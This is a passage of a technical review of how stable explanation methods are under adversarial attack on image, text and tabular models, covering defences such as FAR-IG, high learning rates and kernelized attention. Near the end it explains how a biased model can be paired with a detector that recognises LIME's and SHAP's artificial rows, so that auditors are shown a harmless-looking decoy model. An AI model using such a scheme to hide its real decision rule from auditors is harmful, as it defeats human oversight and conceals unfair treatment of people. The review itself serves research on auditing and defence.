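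Under noise, Integrated Gradients was clearly more stable on the transformer than on any convolutional network. Retention was nearly the same for all four networks, so the transformer's advantage is unlikely to come from discarding more of the difficult images. The transformer also led on the other two datasets, scoring 0.755 against 0.606 for ResNet-50 on COCO (photographs of everyday scenes) and 0.470 against 0.381 on CIFAR-10. But on ImageNet, Grad-CAM was least stable on the transformer, so the advantage also depends on the explanation method.

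The rotation results are weaker evidence about the effect of architecture. The scores for Integrated Gradients differ by only 0.03, and the transformer's score comes from a more selective set of images because it kept just over a third of its predictions, compared with more than half for the other networks.

Rotation is also a problem for the metric. If an explanation highlights a dog's head and the photograph is rotated by 15 degrees, a good explanation should still highlight the head in its new position. FASS compares the two maps pixel by pixel without undoing the rotation, so an explanation that follows the head scores lower. This may account for part of the finding that geometric changes destabilise explanations more than noise does.

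Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar conclude that the choice of explanation method matters more than the choice of network. They report an average gap of 0.21 between Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients, while the largest gap between networks using the same method was 0.09. On ImageNet with noise, however, moving from ResNet-50 to the transformer raised the Integrated Gradients score by 0.126, while switching from Integrated Gradients to Grad-CAM on the transformer raised the score by only 0.054.

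The other three changes left fewer than 0.1% of ImageNet predictions unchanged on every network, too few to compare the networks. The retention rates are also implausible. A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere in the image, so a 20-pixel shift shouldn't change almost every prediction when a 15-degree rotation leaves more than half unchanged. The paper also reports that its smallest retained set has 553 pairs, but 0.1% of its 40,000 ImageNet images would be only 40.

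Its average retention rates don't allow a fair comparison of datasets either. The 63.3% for ImageNet matches the average for rotation and noise alone, while the 11.5% for CIFAR-10 matches the average for all five changes. The average for all five on ImageNet is about 25%.

ImageNet is also the only one of the three datasets on which the networks performed the task they were trained for. For CIFAR-10, the researchers kept the 1,000 ImageNet classes. For COCO, they attached a new output layer with 80 classes but do not describe training it. If that layer was untrained, its predictions were essentially arbitrary, and stable explanations of them would mean little.

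### Six defences on a convolutional network and a transformer

Researchers can only tell whether a defence works equally well on both kinds of network if they train both with it and attack them in the same way. Mehrpanah and colleagues did this in their May 2026 preprint, using ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 on ImageNette. The table gives clean accuracy and the plain gradient's angle-based sensitivity (lower is better).

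| Training | ResNet-50: accuracy | ResNet-50: sensitivity | ViT-B/16: accuracy | ViT-B/16: sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Smooth activation from the start | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 |
| Smooth activation added after training | 10% | 0.00 | 59% | 0.06 |
| Gradient penalty | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
| Sharpness-aware minimization | 79% | 0.30 | 66% | 0.10 |
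| High learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |

The gradient penalty discourages large gradients with respect to the input. The high learning rate is the researchers' own method, implicit curvature regularization.

The high learning rate raised accuracy by six percentage points on both ResNet-50 and the transformer, but it lowered sensitivity by 0.51 on ResNet-50 and by only 0.04 on the transformer. Measured as an angle, the change in the explanation fell from about 36 degrees to 6 on ResNet-50 and from about 6 degrees to 4 on the transformer.

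The transformer had much less room for improvement. Even a perfect defence could have lowered its sensitivity by only 0.11, so the smaller gain doesn't show that the method is worse suited to transformers. In relative terms, sensitivity fell by 84% on ResNet-50 and 36% on the transformer.

The plain gradient exaggerates the difference between the two networks. The undefended ResNet-50 had a sensitivity of 0.61 for the plain gradient, 0.22 for Grad-CAM and 0.10 for Integrated Gradients, while the transformer's figures were 0.11, 0.06 and 0.04. ResNet-50 was therefore five and a half times as sensitive as the transformer with the plain gradient, but only two and a half times as sensitive with Integrated Gradients. The smaller difference still agrees with both benchmarks, in which Integrated Gradients was also more stable on a vision transformer than on ResNet-50 for ImageNet photographs.

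Sharpness-aware minimization was more dependent on the architecture. It halved sensitivity on ResNet-50, but the difference on the transformer wasn't statistically significant.

### How far to trust the comparison

Sensitivity varied greatly from image to image. For the plain gradient on ResNet-50, it was 0.61 ± 0.54 without a defence and 0.10 ± 0.24 with the high learning rate. If these spreads are standard deviations over the 500 test images, the difference between the averages is far too large to be chance. But a spread of 0.24 around an average of 0.10 means a few images still had much less stable explanations than the rest. The significance tests compare images, so they don't show how much the result would vary if the researchers retrained the networks.

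Mehrpanah and colleagues replaced the transformer's usual smooth activation function, GELU, with ReLU so that they could measure the effect of smoothing. In the two smooth-activation rows, they went back to GELU. The row for a smooth activation from the start therefore describes something close to an ordinary vision transformer, and its sensitivity of 0.07 equals that of the high learning rate. Compared with an ordinary transformer, the high learning rate may offer higher accuracy but no clear gain in robustness.

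The activation functions also explain why smoothing the activations after training ruined ResNet-50 but lowered the transformer's accuracy by only eight points. ResNet-50 received softplus with β = 1, while the transformer received GELU, which is much closer to ReLU. The transformer's smaller drop therefore doesn't show that transformers tolerate smoothing better.

All the networks were trained from scratch, and their accuracy was low. The undefended network that Bhusal and colleagues trained on ImageNette reached 96.3%, compared with 77% for this ResNet-50. Most vision transformers in use start from weights learned on a much larger image collection, and Mehrpanah and colleagues leave that case to future work.

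The baseline also makes the rise in accuracy look more impressive. The undefended ResNet-50 used a learning rate of 0.005, and the defended one used 0.5. Mehrpanah and colleagues chose the lower rate because several of the other defences fail to train at higher rates. Someone choosing a learning rate for accuracy alone might have picked a higher one, which would also have provided much of the robustness. They would then gain less from this method than the table shows.

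Adversarial training was probably too weak for a fair comparison. It limited changes to 0.0001 on ResNet-50 and 0.001 on the transformer, while the attack could make changes with a Euclidean length of up to 1. Even if the training limits apply to each of the 150,528 input values separately, the total length could reach only about 0.04 on ResNet-50 and 0.39 on the transformer. The attack took only 10 steps, compared with 50 or 100 in the 2019 experiment by Chen, Wu and colleagues, so a longer search might find larger changes in every row.

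The method also needed an adjustment for the transformer, because a single high learning rate made training unstable. Mehrpanah and colleagues traced the instability to the final classification layer. The curvature of the loss with respect to that layer's weights grows with the squared length of the feature vector it receives, and vision transformers tend to produce long vectors. They therefore trained the final layer at a learning rate of 0.01 and the rest of the network at 0.1. They used the same ten-to-one ratio in all their transformer experiments, without separate tuning.

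### Smaller networks reverse the order

Mehrpanah and colleagues repeated the test with smaller networks on CIFAR-10 and on STL-10, which has larger images but few labelled training examples. The plain gradient's sensitivity shows that the transformer's advantage on ImageNette doesn't hold everywhere:

| Dataset | Network | Undefended | High learning rate | Gradient penalty | Adversarial training |
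|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette | ResNet-50 | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| ImageNette | ViT-B/16 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| STL-10 | ResNet-34 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| STL-10 | ViT-Tiny | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT-Tiny | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

On STL-10, the undefended transformer was more than twice as sensitive as the convolutional network. Mehrpanah and colleagues explain that transformers need a lot of data and didn't train reliably on such a small dataset. The amount of training data can therefore matter as much as the architecture.

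None of the three defences in the table was best for every network, or even for every transformer. The high learning rate lowered sensitivity in all six cases, but by only 0.04 on the STL-10 transformer, where sensitivity could have fallen much further. It was the best defence on ImageNette and on the CIFAR-10 transformer, but adversarial training did better on the CIFAR-10 convolutional network and the STL-10 transformer. The gradient penalty made explanations on the CIFAR-10 convolutional network much less stable.

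In a smaller experiment with three-layer networks trained on MNIST, sensitivity fell steadily as the learning rate rose. The effect appeared well before training converged, although the theory behind the method assumes a network close to convergence.

### Why attention maps are different

The defences above make gradients more stable, but Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that they often don't stabilise a transformer's attention maps and can make them less stable.

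Their argument starts from the way a standard transformer computes attention. Each patch gets a numerical score for its relevance to the patch being updated. An operation called softmax turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

weight of patch j = exp(sⱼ) / Σ exp(sₖ)

The entropy of the weights measures how evenly they are spread:

entropy = −Σ aⱼ ln aⱼ

where aⱼ is the weight of patch j. Entropy is 0 if one patch has all the weight and reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the number of patches, if all the weights are equal.

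The rest of the argument has four steps:

1. A high learning rate tends to produce larger weights in the part of the network that computes the scores, so the scores themselves can be larger.
2. Larger scores concentrate the attention on fewer patches. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Doubling the scores gives 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02.
3. Concentrated attention has lower entropy. In this example, it falls from 0.83 to 0.44, compared with a maximum of 1.10 for three patches.
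4. Concentrated attention leaves more room for an attack. If an attack swaps the scores of the first and last patches, the weights move by a Euclidean distance of 0.81 in the original case and 1.20 after doubling. If all the weights had to stay almost equal, no attack could move them far.

For the link between the learning rate and entropy, Mehrpanah and colleagues rely on an earlier theorem about the lowest entropy an attention layer can reach. For large scores and many patches, this minimum is at least of the order of:

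T × σ × exp(−σ × σₓ)

T is the number of patches, σ measures the size of the weights that produce the scores, and σₓ the size of the layer's input. As σ grows, the exponential eventually dominates and the minimum falls towards zero. A high learning rate can therefore lower the curvature that affects gradients while letting an attack alter the attention more.

Gradient explanations pass through the same attention layers, so the problem still affects them to some extent. Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that the layers' effects multiply in a gradient, so regularising the final layer can control the total effect. By contrast, people read attention maps from individual layers or add them together, so one concentrated layer can make the explanation unstable.

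The theorem supports a weaker conclusion than the argument suggests. It assumes the attacker can choose any attention map with enough entropy, even one that no small change to the image could produce. Lower entropy therefore raises the upper bound on how far an attack could move the attention, but an actual attack may not move it any further.

### Replacing softmax

Mehrpanah and colleagues tested whether softmax is the obstacle by training transformers with kernelized attention, which applies an activation function to each patch's internal vectors and multiplies the results, without forcing the weights to add up to 1. If softmax is the obstacle, a high learning rate should make attention maps more stable in these transformers.

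The measurements on ImageNette covered five kinds of attention map. Attention rollout and attention flow trace the attention weights back through all the layers, and another method combines attention with gradients.

| Attention map | Softmax, undefended | Softmax, high learning rate | Kernelized, undefended | Kernelized, high learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
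| Average over layers | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Attention rollout | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Attention flow | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Attention with gradients | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.73 | 1.01 |
| Average entropy (maximum 5.27) | 5.26 | 5.03 | 4.66 | 4.22 |

With softmax, the high learning rate made four of the five maps less stable and left the other unchanged. With kernelized attention, it made three maps more stable, left one unchanged, and made the map that combines attention with gradients considerably less stable.

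These gains are relative to the undefended kernelized network, which started out much less stable on most maps. Even with the high learning rate, kernelized attention was less stable than undefended softmax attention on every map except attention flow (0.15 compared with 0.19), and much less stable on the map with gradients. The networks may also differ in size, because the table labels the softmax network ViT-Tiny while its caption describes both as ViT-B/16.

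Much of the undefended softmax network's stability came from attention maps that carried little information. Their average entropy was 5.26 out of a possible 5.27, so they gave almost equal weight to every patch, much like a constant heat map. The high learning rate produced more concentrated maps, and some robustness may have been lost because those maps single out particular parts of the image.

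The smaller datasets fit the theory less well. On CIFAR-10 with softmax, the high learning rate lowered the last layer's sensitivity from 0.91 to 0.00 and improved two other maps, although the theory predicted no benefit. Average entropy was nearly the same for every softmax network on that dataset, while the last layer's sensitivity ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. These figures don't contradict the theorem, which concerns the lowest possible entropy rather than the average over ordinary images. They show that average entropy can't predict which attention maps will be robust.

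On CIFAR-10 with kernelized attention, four of the five maps became more stable, as the theory predicts. But on STL-10 four became less stable, with sensitivity for attention rollout rising from 0.12 to 0.61. Mehrpanah and colleagues again attribute this to the shortage of training data. Removing softmax is therefore not enough to make a high learning rate work, and the CIFAR-10 softmax results suggest that removing it isn't always necessary.

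Kernelized attention worked only with the GELU activation function. Closely related functions, including softplus, didn't give the same benefit, and the researchers leave the explanation to future work. If normalisation were the only obstacle, the choice between such similar functions should matter much less.

Adversarial training also did better than the high learning rate on several of these maps. On the kernelized ImageNette network, it lowered the last layer's sensitivity from 0.47 to 0.17 and made the map with gradients slightly more stable, from 0.73 to 0.62. On the softmax network, it slightly improved four of the five maps, and average entropy rose almost to its maximum.

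Mehrpanah and colleagues present kernelized attention as a way to test their explanation, not as a finished defence. A network that uses it can't reuse the weights of existing pretrained transformers. A simpler alternative is to keep softmax and divide the scores by a number greater than 1, known as the temperature. In the three-patch example, a temperature of 2 turns weights of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 back into 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. This limits what an attack can do, but it also flattens the map. Applying it after training changes the network's calculations and can lower its accuracy.

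## What changes when the input is text?

An attack on an image adds a small number to each pixel, and almost any result is still a valid image. Words can't be changed in such small steps. A text classifier first converts each word into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers, and a slightly altered embedding usually matches no word. Someone who can only edit the text has to swap whole words, so the gradient searches used on images don't carry over directly.

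The size of a change is also harder to define. A limit of 8/255 per pixel means the same thing for every photograph, but words have no comparable unit. Counting altered letters fails because words with similar spellings can have unrelated meanings. Counting altered words treats all substitutions alike, although replacing "film" with "movie" hardly affects a review and replacing "good" with "bad" reverses it. A faithful explanation may have to change when the meaning does, so a changed explanation can count as a sign of fragility only if the test keeps the meaning nearly constant.

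### How word-substitution tests work

*Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers* (Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues, 2022) adapts the attribution attack to text with a search called TEF. The search first hides each word in turn and ranks the words by how much hiding them changes the explanation. It then works down the ranking, tries several synonyms for each word, and keeps the one that changes the explanation most without changing the predicted class. Replacements must be the same part of speech, common words such as "the" stay as they are, and the search stops once it has replaced a set share of the text. TEF needs the model's outputs and explanations but not its weights.

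TEF chooses synonyms without regard to context, so a replacement can change what the text says. In one news item, the search replaced "rumsfeld" with "clinton", a different politician, and "location" with "places". The explanation changed almost completely, with a correlation of −0.07 between the original and new word scores, while the probability of the correct label fell only from 0.99 to 0.97.

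A later search, TEA, is designed to avoid such substitutions. In *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers*, Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues (2022) took the replacements from a masked language model, a network trained to fill in missing words, so they usually fit the sentence. In a film review that reads "press the delete key", TEF replaced "press" with "newspaper", while TEA replaced it with "hit".

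### The text robustness constant

To give more weight to changes that a reader would miss, the TEA paper divides the change in the explanation by the change in meaning:

k(s) = max d(A(s′), A(s)) / dₛ(s′, s)

Here s is the original text, s′ is the altered text, and A is the attribution. The maximum is over all allowed substitutions that keep the predicted class. This text robustness constant has the same form as the local Lipschitz ratio, but uses a distance in meaning instead of the length of the input change. A lower constant means a more robust explanation.

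The attribution distance d is (1 − c)/2, where c is the correlation between the two sets of word scores. It is 0 for identical patterns and 1 for opposite ones. The semantic distance dₛ uses the same formula, but c is the cosine similarity between two lists of numbers that a sentence encoder produces, one for each whole text. Ivankay and colleagues used two encoders, the Universal Sentence Encoder and the newer MiniLM.

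Replacing "press" with "hit" gave a correlation of −0.05 and a semantic similarity of 0.98. The attribution distance is then 0.525 and the semantic distance 0.02, for a constant of about 26 (the paper gives 30, presumably from unrounded values). Replacing it with "newspaper" gave a correlation of 0.6 and a similarity of 0.8, for a constant of about 1. The explanation changed 2.6 times as much with "hit", but most of the difference between the constants comes from the semantic distance, which was ten times smaller. Dividing by such a small distance makes the constant sensitive to slight errors. If the encoder had produced a similarity of 0.99 instead of 0.98, the constant would have doubled.

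An altered text can keep its meaning and still read oddly, so the paper also measures fluency and grammar. For fluency, it uses the relative increase in perplexity under GPT-2. Perplexity is high when a language model assigns a low probability to the words. This increase can replace the semantic distance in the formula, but the ratio is not meaningful if a substitution makes the text more predictable. For grammar, the paper counts new errors found by a grammar checker.

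### Six classifiers, three explanation methods

The TEA experiments covered five English datasets of news articles and reviews. On each, the researchers trained a convolutional network, two LSTMs (recurrent networks that process text word by word) and three transformers: BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. They tested the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients on all six, and attention weights on the three transformers and the LSTM with an attention layer. That makes 16 pairs of classifier and explanation method per dataset.

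The researchers varied the maximum share of replaced words from 1% to 40% and measured the area under the curve of the constant. For most pairs, TEA's area was 30–50% larger than TEF's with the semantic distances and 50–150% larger with perplexity. TEF, the older search, had therefore made explanations look more robust than they were.

These ranges compare two attacks and don't rank the architectures. The paper plots results for individual classifiers but gives numbers only as ranges over all 16 pairs. Ivankay and colleagues had already found with TEF that no classifier or explanation method was immune, and that substitutions found on one model also altered the explanations of others. Any ranking would also have to allow for differences in accuracy. On short film reviews, accuracy ranged from 73.0% for the convolutional network to 87.7% for RoBERTa, with BERT at 82.2%.

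Even TEA's constants are only lower limits. Each constant is defined as the largest ratio of change in the explanation to semantic distance, but the published algorithm picks the substitution that changes the explanation most, whatever its semantic distance. Another substitution might change the explanation slightly less and the meaning far less, which would give a higher constant.

### Two defences for medical text

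Ivankay, Rigotti and Frossard (2023), in *DARE*, tested two defences on three kinds of medical text, with a different transformer for each:

- RoBERTa predicted patients' ratings, in five classes, from 215,063 drug reviews.
- BioLinkBERT, a model for biomedical text, assigned any of ten labels to 1,852 abstracts of cancer research.
- Clinical-Longformer, a model for long clinical documents, assigned any of 50 disease codes to 59,647 hospital discharge summaries, which average about 2,500 words.

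Their test, also called DARE, works like TEA but takes replacement words from language models suited to each kind of text. For the cancer abstracts, they chose PubMedBERT, whose top five predictions included the hidden word 91% of the time, compared with 79% for ordinary BERT. The search could replace up to 5% of the words, or 0.5% in the discharge summaries. Where a text could have several labels, the whole set of predicted labels had to stay the same. They measured semantic distance with a sentence encoder for medical text.

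One defence is adversarial training, which replaces words to raise the classification loss and then trains on the altered texts. The other, FAR-IG, adapts the FAR framework from images and also penalises changes in the explanation:

minimise the average of (1 − δ) ℓ(s′) + δ d(A(s′), A(s))

Here ℓ is the classification loss, A is Integrated Gradients, and δ weights the explanation term. FAR's original search changes pixels in small steps, so the researchers replaced it with DARE's word substitutions. They set δ to 0.7 for the drug reviews and 0.85 for the cancer abstracts.

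The last four columns of the table give the average cosine similarity between explanations before and after the attack. DeepLIFT is an explanation method that compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input. F1 combines the share of predicted labels that are correct (precision) with the share of true labels that the model predicts (recall).

| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Clean F1 | Plain gradient | DeepLIFT | Integrated Gradients | Attention |
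|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug reviews | Undefended | 90% | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Drug reviews | Adversarial training | 92% | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| Drug reviews | FAR-IG | 92% | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Cancer abstracts | Undefended | 95% | 0.82 | 0.67 | −0.09 | 0.06 | 0.66 |
| Cancer abstracts | Adversarial training | 94% | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
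| Cancer abstracts | FAR-IG | 92% | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.24 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| Discharge summaries | Undefended | 92% | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| Discharge summaries | Adversarial training | 90% | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.76 |

FAR-IG did best in every comparison that included it. For Integrated Gradients, it raised the similarity by 0.38 on the drug reviews and 0.59 on the cancer abstracts. Similarity also rose for the other explanation methods, although FAR-IG training used only Integrated Gradients.

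Adversarial training was less consistent. On the cancer abstracts, it produced about two-thirds of FAR-IG's gain for Integrated Gradients, and it had also produced most of the gain in many of the image experiments. But it raised the similarity by only 0.01 on the drug reviews and not at all on the discharge summaries.

The defenses' effect on accuracy also depended on the dataset. On the drug reviews, both defended models were two points more accurate than the undefended one. On the cancer abstracts, FAR-IG's accuracy fell by only three points, but its F1 fell from 0.82 to 0.73. Accuracy fell less because most of the ten labels don't apply to a given abstract, so a model can score well by correctly leaving them out. FAR-IG's precision dropped from 0.78 to 0.62 because it assigned many more wrong labels. The higher δ or the much smaller dataset may be the cause, but the experiment doesn't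 separate their effects.

The paper has no FAR-IG result for the discharge summaries, so the longest texts have results only for the weaker defence. It doesn't explain the gap, but memory is a likely reason, since FAR training has to store the calculations of several forward and backward passes, which the paper lists as a limitation.

The comparison between the defences is also uneven. FAR-IG altered 60% of the texts in each training batch, twice the share that adversarial training altered. It trained against the same kind of search that the test used, so a different attack might reduce its advantage.

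### A one-word change

In one drug review, for example, a patient who had taken the antidepressant Zoloft for five months reported "no side effects except sexual dysfunction", but did not feel "much better or happier" and was drowsy. All three models predicted the same rating with a probability of 1.0 before and after the attack.

In the undefended model, changing "happier" to "anything" gave a cosine similarity of −0.32. Words that had counted towards the rating now counted against it, and vice versa. In the adversarially trained model, changing "happier" to "stronger" gave a similarity of −0.05. In the FAR-IG model, the most damaging change the search found, from "sexual" to "nerve", left the similarity at 0.79.

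The search chose a different substitution for each model, so the example compares the worst change it found for each, not three responses to the same edit. The example is also more extreme than the averages, which were 0.48 for the undefended model and 0.86 for FAR-IG.

### What the constants add

The text robustness constants for the same experiment (lower is better) also favour FAR-IG:

| Dataset | Training | Plain gradient | DeepLIFT | Integrated Gradients | Attention |
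|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug reviews | Undefended | 0.69 | 4.1 | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| Drug reviews | Adversarial training | 0.45 | 3.7 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| Drug reviews | FAR-IG | 0.35 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.73 |
| Cancer abstracts | Undefended | 0.76 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 0.77 |
| Cancer abstracts | Adversarial training | 0.45 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 0.59 |
| Cancer abstracts | FAR-IG | 0.35 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.30 |
| Discharge summaries | Undefended | 3.1 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 0.94 |
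| Discharge summaries | Adversarial training | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 0.63 |

According to the paper, FAR-IG consistently lowers the constants by 40–60%, but its table shows reductions from 38% for DeepLIFT on the cancer abstracts to 76% for Integrated Gradients on the drug reviews.

A lower constant doesn't always mean a more stable explanation. On the discharge summaries, adversarial training lowered the constant for Integrated Gradients from 2.8 to 2.5, but the cosine similarity between explanations was 0.00 with and without it. The constant fell because its denominator grew as the average semantic similarity of the altered texts to the originals dropped from 0.82 to 0.80. Making attacks easier to notice would be a benefit if the attacker had no subtler option, but DARE's published algorithm, like TEA's, doesn't search for the subtlest substitution, so the drop in similarity may be incidental.

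Dividing by the change in the text's meaning also reverses a comparison between datasets. The undefended model's Integrated Gradients explanations changed far more on the cancer abstracts than on the drug reviews (similarities of 0.06 and 0.48). But the abstracts have the better constant, 2.2 compared with 3.3, because the substitutions changed their meaning more, as measured by the encoder.

The usefulness of this allowance depends on the encoder, which missed some obvious changes of meaning. In one drug review, "another failed med" became "another miracle med", and the encoder gave the two versions a similarity of 1.0. In another, the patient wrote that other antidepressants had made them more anxious. The search changed this to say that they never had, and the similarity was 0.97. Masked language models propose words that fit the surrounding text, and an opposite often fits as well as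 a synonym.

When an alteration changes what a text says but the model still predicts the same rating, a changed explanation isn't clearly a fault. The mistake is arguably in the model's prediction. The results for medical text therefore probably include some changes that a faithful explanation ought to show. Having people check the altered texts would help separate these cases from real fragility.

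### Consistency across training runs

REGEX, another 2023 method for text, addresses the kind of stability in which an explanation stays the same when the model is retrained. Li, He and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification*, designed it mainly to make explanations more faithful. It adds three terms to the classification loss:

1. A gradient penalty keeps the input gradients small.
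2. A form of adversarial training searches for small changes to the embeddings that alter the output most, and penalises the alteration.
3. An explanation term pushes the model's attention weights towards the Integrated Gradients scores, both for the full text and for a copy without its lowest-scoring words.

Training takes 2.1 times as long as usual. F1 on the six datasets changed by between −0.8 and +1.8 points.

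Li and colleagues tested consistency by training the same BERT model from four random starting points and comparing the 25% of words ranked most important by each pair of models. The Jaccard overlap averaged 0.49 with REGEX and 0.36 with ordinary training. These values correspond to top-k overlaps of about 66% and 53%, so two REGEX models still disagreed on about a third of the most important words. The test used explanations based on attention weights, which REGEX trains directly, so other explanation methods might show a smaller gain. The test didn't include attacks on the input, and its result can't be compared with DARE's.

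REGEX also improved most scores for faithfulness, but a control experiment casts doubt on part of that gain. One measure, sufficiency, is higher when the model's prediction holds with only the selected words as input. On AmazInstr (Amazon reviews), REGEX raised sufficiency from 0.17 to 0.58 for words selected by Integrated Gradients, but it rose almost as much for words selected at random, from 0.16 to 0.52. REGEX had mostly made the model less sensitive to missing words, which improves the score of any explanation. On SST (film reviews), sufficiency rose from 0.42 to 0.71 for DeepLIFT but fell from 0.38 to 0.30 for random words, which is better evidence that the explanations became more faithful.

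### Large language models

The classifiers in the DARE experiments have between 108 and 149 million parameters, far fewer than current chatbots. Scaling up FAR-IG would take a lot of compute because its training differentiates through the explanation. Li and colleagues leave large language models to future work.

*EnsembleSHAP* (Wang and Jia, March 2026) avoids these drawbacks because it needs only the model's outputs, but it protects against a different attack. Instead of changing the explanation and keeping the prediction the same, as in an attribution attack, the attacker changes the prediction and keeps the explanation the same so that the altered words don't stand out.

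EnsembleSHAP explains a particular kind of classifier that takes many random groups of k words from a text, hides the rest, and lets the model label each group. The most common label wins. Some defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers from a language model, use this kind of vote to decide whether to accept a prompt. For a text of n words, EnsembleSHAP gives word i the score:

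(1/n) × (share of the groups containing word i that received the winning label)

Suppose a prompt has three words, each group contains two of them, and the model labels a group "harmful" whenever it includes word 1. Two of the three groups get that label, so the prompt is rejected. Word 1 scores 1/3 because the model labelled both of its groups harmful. Words 2 and 3 score 1/6 each, although neither affected any label. The scores add up to 2/3, the winning label's share of the vote.

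The classifier already uses the votes to make its decision, so the explanation adds only about 0.03 seconds. LIME or SHAP would have to repeat the whole vote for every altered copy of the text, which could take over a million model calls with more than 1,000 copies and more than 1,000 groups.

Wang and Jia prove a guarantee about attacks that change a few words to flip the prediction. It concerns whether the top-scoring words will include the changed ones. It doesn't limit how far the scores can move when the prediction stays the same, so it doesn't protect against the substitutions that TEA and DARE search for.

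## What changes when the input is a table and the explainer is LIME or SHAP?

Unlike EnsembleSHAP, LIME and ordinary SHAP have to run the model on extra inputs, which for a table are rows the software makes up. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) showed that anyone who controls the model can exploit these rows to hide what the model relies on.

### How LIME and SHAP make up rows

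LIME makes altered copies of a row by adding random noise to each column separately. Kernel SHAP, the version used in most of these experiments, keeps the original values in a random subset of columns and fills in the rest from a small set of background rows. Slack and colleagues used the centres of ten clusters of training data as the background.

LIME and SHAP both ignore the relationships between columns when they alter a row. *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception* (Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja, 2021) gives the example of a table of houses. If SHAP keeps the size of a large house and takes the price from a background row, it often creates a large house at the price of a small one. LIME's noise can give a defendant 2.3 previous convictions, or a negative number. When Slack and colleagues plotted real rows from a criminal justice dataset alongside LIME's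 altered copies, the two groups looked clearly different.

Artificial rows are a problem even when nobody has designed the model to fool the explainer. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) criticises SHAP and related methods for filling in values without regard to extrapolation, which means predicting for inputs unlike the training data. The explanation therefore depends partly on how the model treats cases that never occur.

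### Hiding a biased model

The attack by Slack and colleagues combines a biased model, a harmless-looking model and a detector trained to tell real rows from the artificial ones that LIME and SHAP generate. The biased model makes the decisions about real people. When the detector classifies a row as artificial, the harmless-looking model supplies the output instead, so LIME and SHAP describe a model that makes no real decisions.

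Unlike an attribution attack, this attack alters the model rather than the input. Top-k overlap and similar metrics don't apply, because there is no altered input to compare with the original. Researchers instead count how often the explanation ranks the sensitive column, such as race or gender, as the most important.

Slack and colleagues used COMPAS (6,172 defendants in Florida), German Credit (1,000 loan applicants), and Communities and Crime (1,994 US communities). The biased model was a simple rule. For COMPAS, it predicted a high risk of reoffending for African American defendants and a low risk for everyone else. The detector was a random forest, a tree ensemble that trains each tree separately. The harmless model used one or two decoy columns, which contained random values in COMPAS and Communities and Crime. In German Credit, the decoy was the loan rate as a percentage of income.

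The table shows how often the sensitive column was no longer ranked the most important, and how often the model built to fool SHAP still made the biased decision on real rows.

| Dataset | Hidden from LIME, one decoy | Hidden from SHAP, one decoy | Hidden from SHAP, two decoys | Biased decision kept (SHAP attack) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 67% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 71% | 75% |
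| German Credit | 91% | 85% | – | 80% |

LIME was easier to fool than SHAP. The model built to fool LIME made the biased decision on every real row, but the model built to fool SHAP hid its bias partly by applying the biased rule to fewer real rows. On Communities and Crime, it disagreed with that rule on 25% of real rows. A harmless decoy that decided at random would agree with the rule about half the time, so this suggests that the detector sent roughly half of the real rows to the decoy.

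The attack depends on how well the detector recognises artificial rows. On COMPAS, LIME withstood the attack until the detector's F1 score reached about 0.8, then failed almost completely. SHAP began to fail at about 0.45, but more gradually. An auditor can therefore defend LIME and SHAP by making the artificial rows harder to recognise.

### More realistic rows

*Improving LIME Robustness with Smarter Locality Sampling* (Saito, Capel and colleagues, 2020) replaces LIME's noise with rows generated by CTGAN, a model for tabular data. CTGAN trains two networks against each other: a generator that produces rows and a discriminator that learns to distinguish them from real ones. In a stricter version of the defence, the discriminator also filters out the least convincing rows before LIME uses them.

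The experiment used a random forest as the black-box model and included two attackers. The weaker one trained its detector on ordinary LIME rows, while the stronger one had full access to the new generator. The table shows the share of explanations that revealed the sensitive column.

| Test | Ordinary LIME | CTGAN | CTGAN with filter | CTGAN with filter, stronger attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
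| COMPAS, race ranked first | 0.0% | 99.7% | 99.9% | 84.3% |
| German Credit, gender ranked first | 0.0% | 61.2% | 60.8% | 28.8% |
| Communities and Crime, race ranked first | 0.0% | 2.2% | 7.0% | 6.2% |
| Communities and Crime, race in top 10 | 9.2% | 31.3% | 84.0% | 83.2% |

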